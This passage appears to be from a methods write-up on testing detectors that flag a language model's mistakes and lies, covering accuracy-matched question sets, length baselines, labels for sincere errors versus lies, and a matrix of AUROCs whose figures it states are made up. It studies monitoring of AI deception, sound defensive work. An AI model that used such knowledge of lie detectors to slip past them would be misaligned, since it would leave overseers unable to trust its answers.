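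The detector should score text the model has just written. Many tests use fixed pairs of questions and replies instead, so *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) adds a separate test on the model's own output.

Removing the options changes which questions a model gets wrong, so comparing a detector across the two formats requires matching the model's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right with options and 500 right without them, with 450 right both ways and 200 wrong both ways. Testing the detector on these 650 questions gives both formats the same questions and the same share of errors. But the 350 questions left out include many borderline cases, so researchers should also report results for all 1,000.

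The other 350 questions can show whether a detector has learned only which topics are difficult. The model gets 300 of them right only with options and 50 right only without. A detector that judges only the question will rank these 350 in the same order in both formats, even though every question answered correctly in one format is answered incorrectly in the other, so its two AUROCs will average 0.5. A higher average means that the detector responds to the answer.

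A detector should beat a baseline that uses only answer length, and it should still work among answers of similar length. Researchers can also check whether a probe merely copies the model's output on true/false questions by calculating its AUROC separately for "true" and "false" answers. A probe that only copies will score 0.5 on each.

Every answer also needs one label for whether it is correct and another for whether it matches the model's belief. The neutral questions that establish the belief should have the same format as the answer. The test must include sincere mistakes and lies that happen to be true. Otherwise, almost every lie will also be an error, and an error detector will look like a lie detector.

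### Reading the results as a matrix

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) apply the logic of the multitrait-multimethod matrix to language model benchmarks. Such work compares the total scores of many models. For a detector, the matrix can instead hold AUROCs computed over individual answers. The figures here are made up.

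| Trained on | Mistakes, multiple choice | Mistakes, free-form | Lies, multiple choice | Lies, free-form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes, multiple choice | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Mistakes, free-form | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Lies, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Lies, free-form | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Researchers usually validate a detector only on data that matches its training data, which gives figures like 0.88 and 0.90. These figures show that the detector can work, but they are not evidence that it transfers to other kinds of data.

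The score of 0.78 is the evidence that mistake detection transfers to free-form answers. The fairest comparison is with the 0.85 below it, because both detectors were tested on the same free-form answers. Training on multiple-choice answers instead of free-form ones therefore lowered the score by 0.07. The gap between 0.78 and 0.88 could also reflect a difference in how hard the two sets of answers are to judge.

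The lie detector trained on multiple choice scores only 0.62 on free-form lies, compared with 0.86 for one trained on free-form lies. It scores only slightly higher than the two error detectors (0.56 and 0.57), so there is little sign that it learned to recognise lies in general.

The error detector scored 0.58 at picking out lies in multiple-choice answers, the format it was trained on. This low score is reassuring, because a score of 0.75 there and only 0.56 on free-form lies would probably mean the detector had learned something about multiple-choice answers that has little to do with mistakes.

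AUROC measures only ranking, so the researchers need two more matrices with the same layout. One would hold the ECE and the direction of the error. The other would hold the share of bad answers caught and the share of good answers flagged at the unadjusted threshold from the training format.

A matrix like this still uses questions that researchers chose, so the operator also needs a labelled sample from real use. Checking only the alarms takes the least labelling. The weaker detector flags 159 of every 1,000 answers, and checking those would show that only 12 are errors, but it wouldn't reveal the errors that the detector missed. Labelling all 1,000 answers would turn up only about 20 errors, and if the detector caught 12 of them, its true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%.
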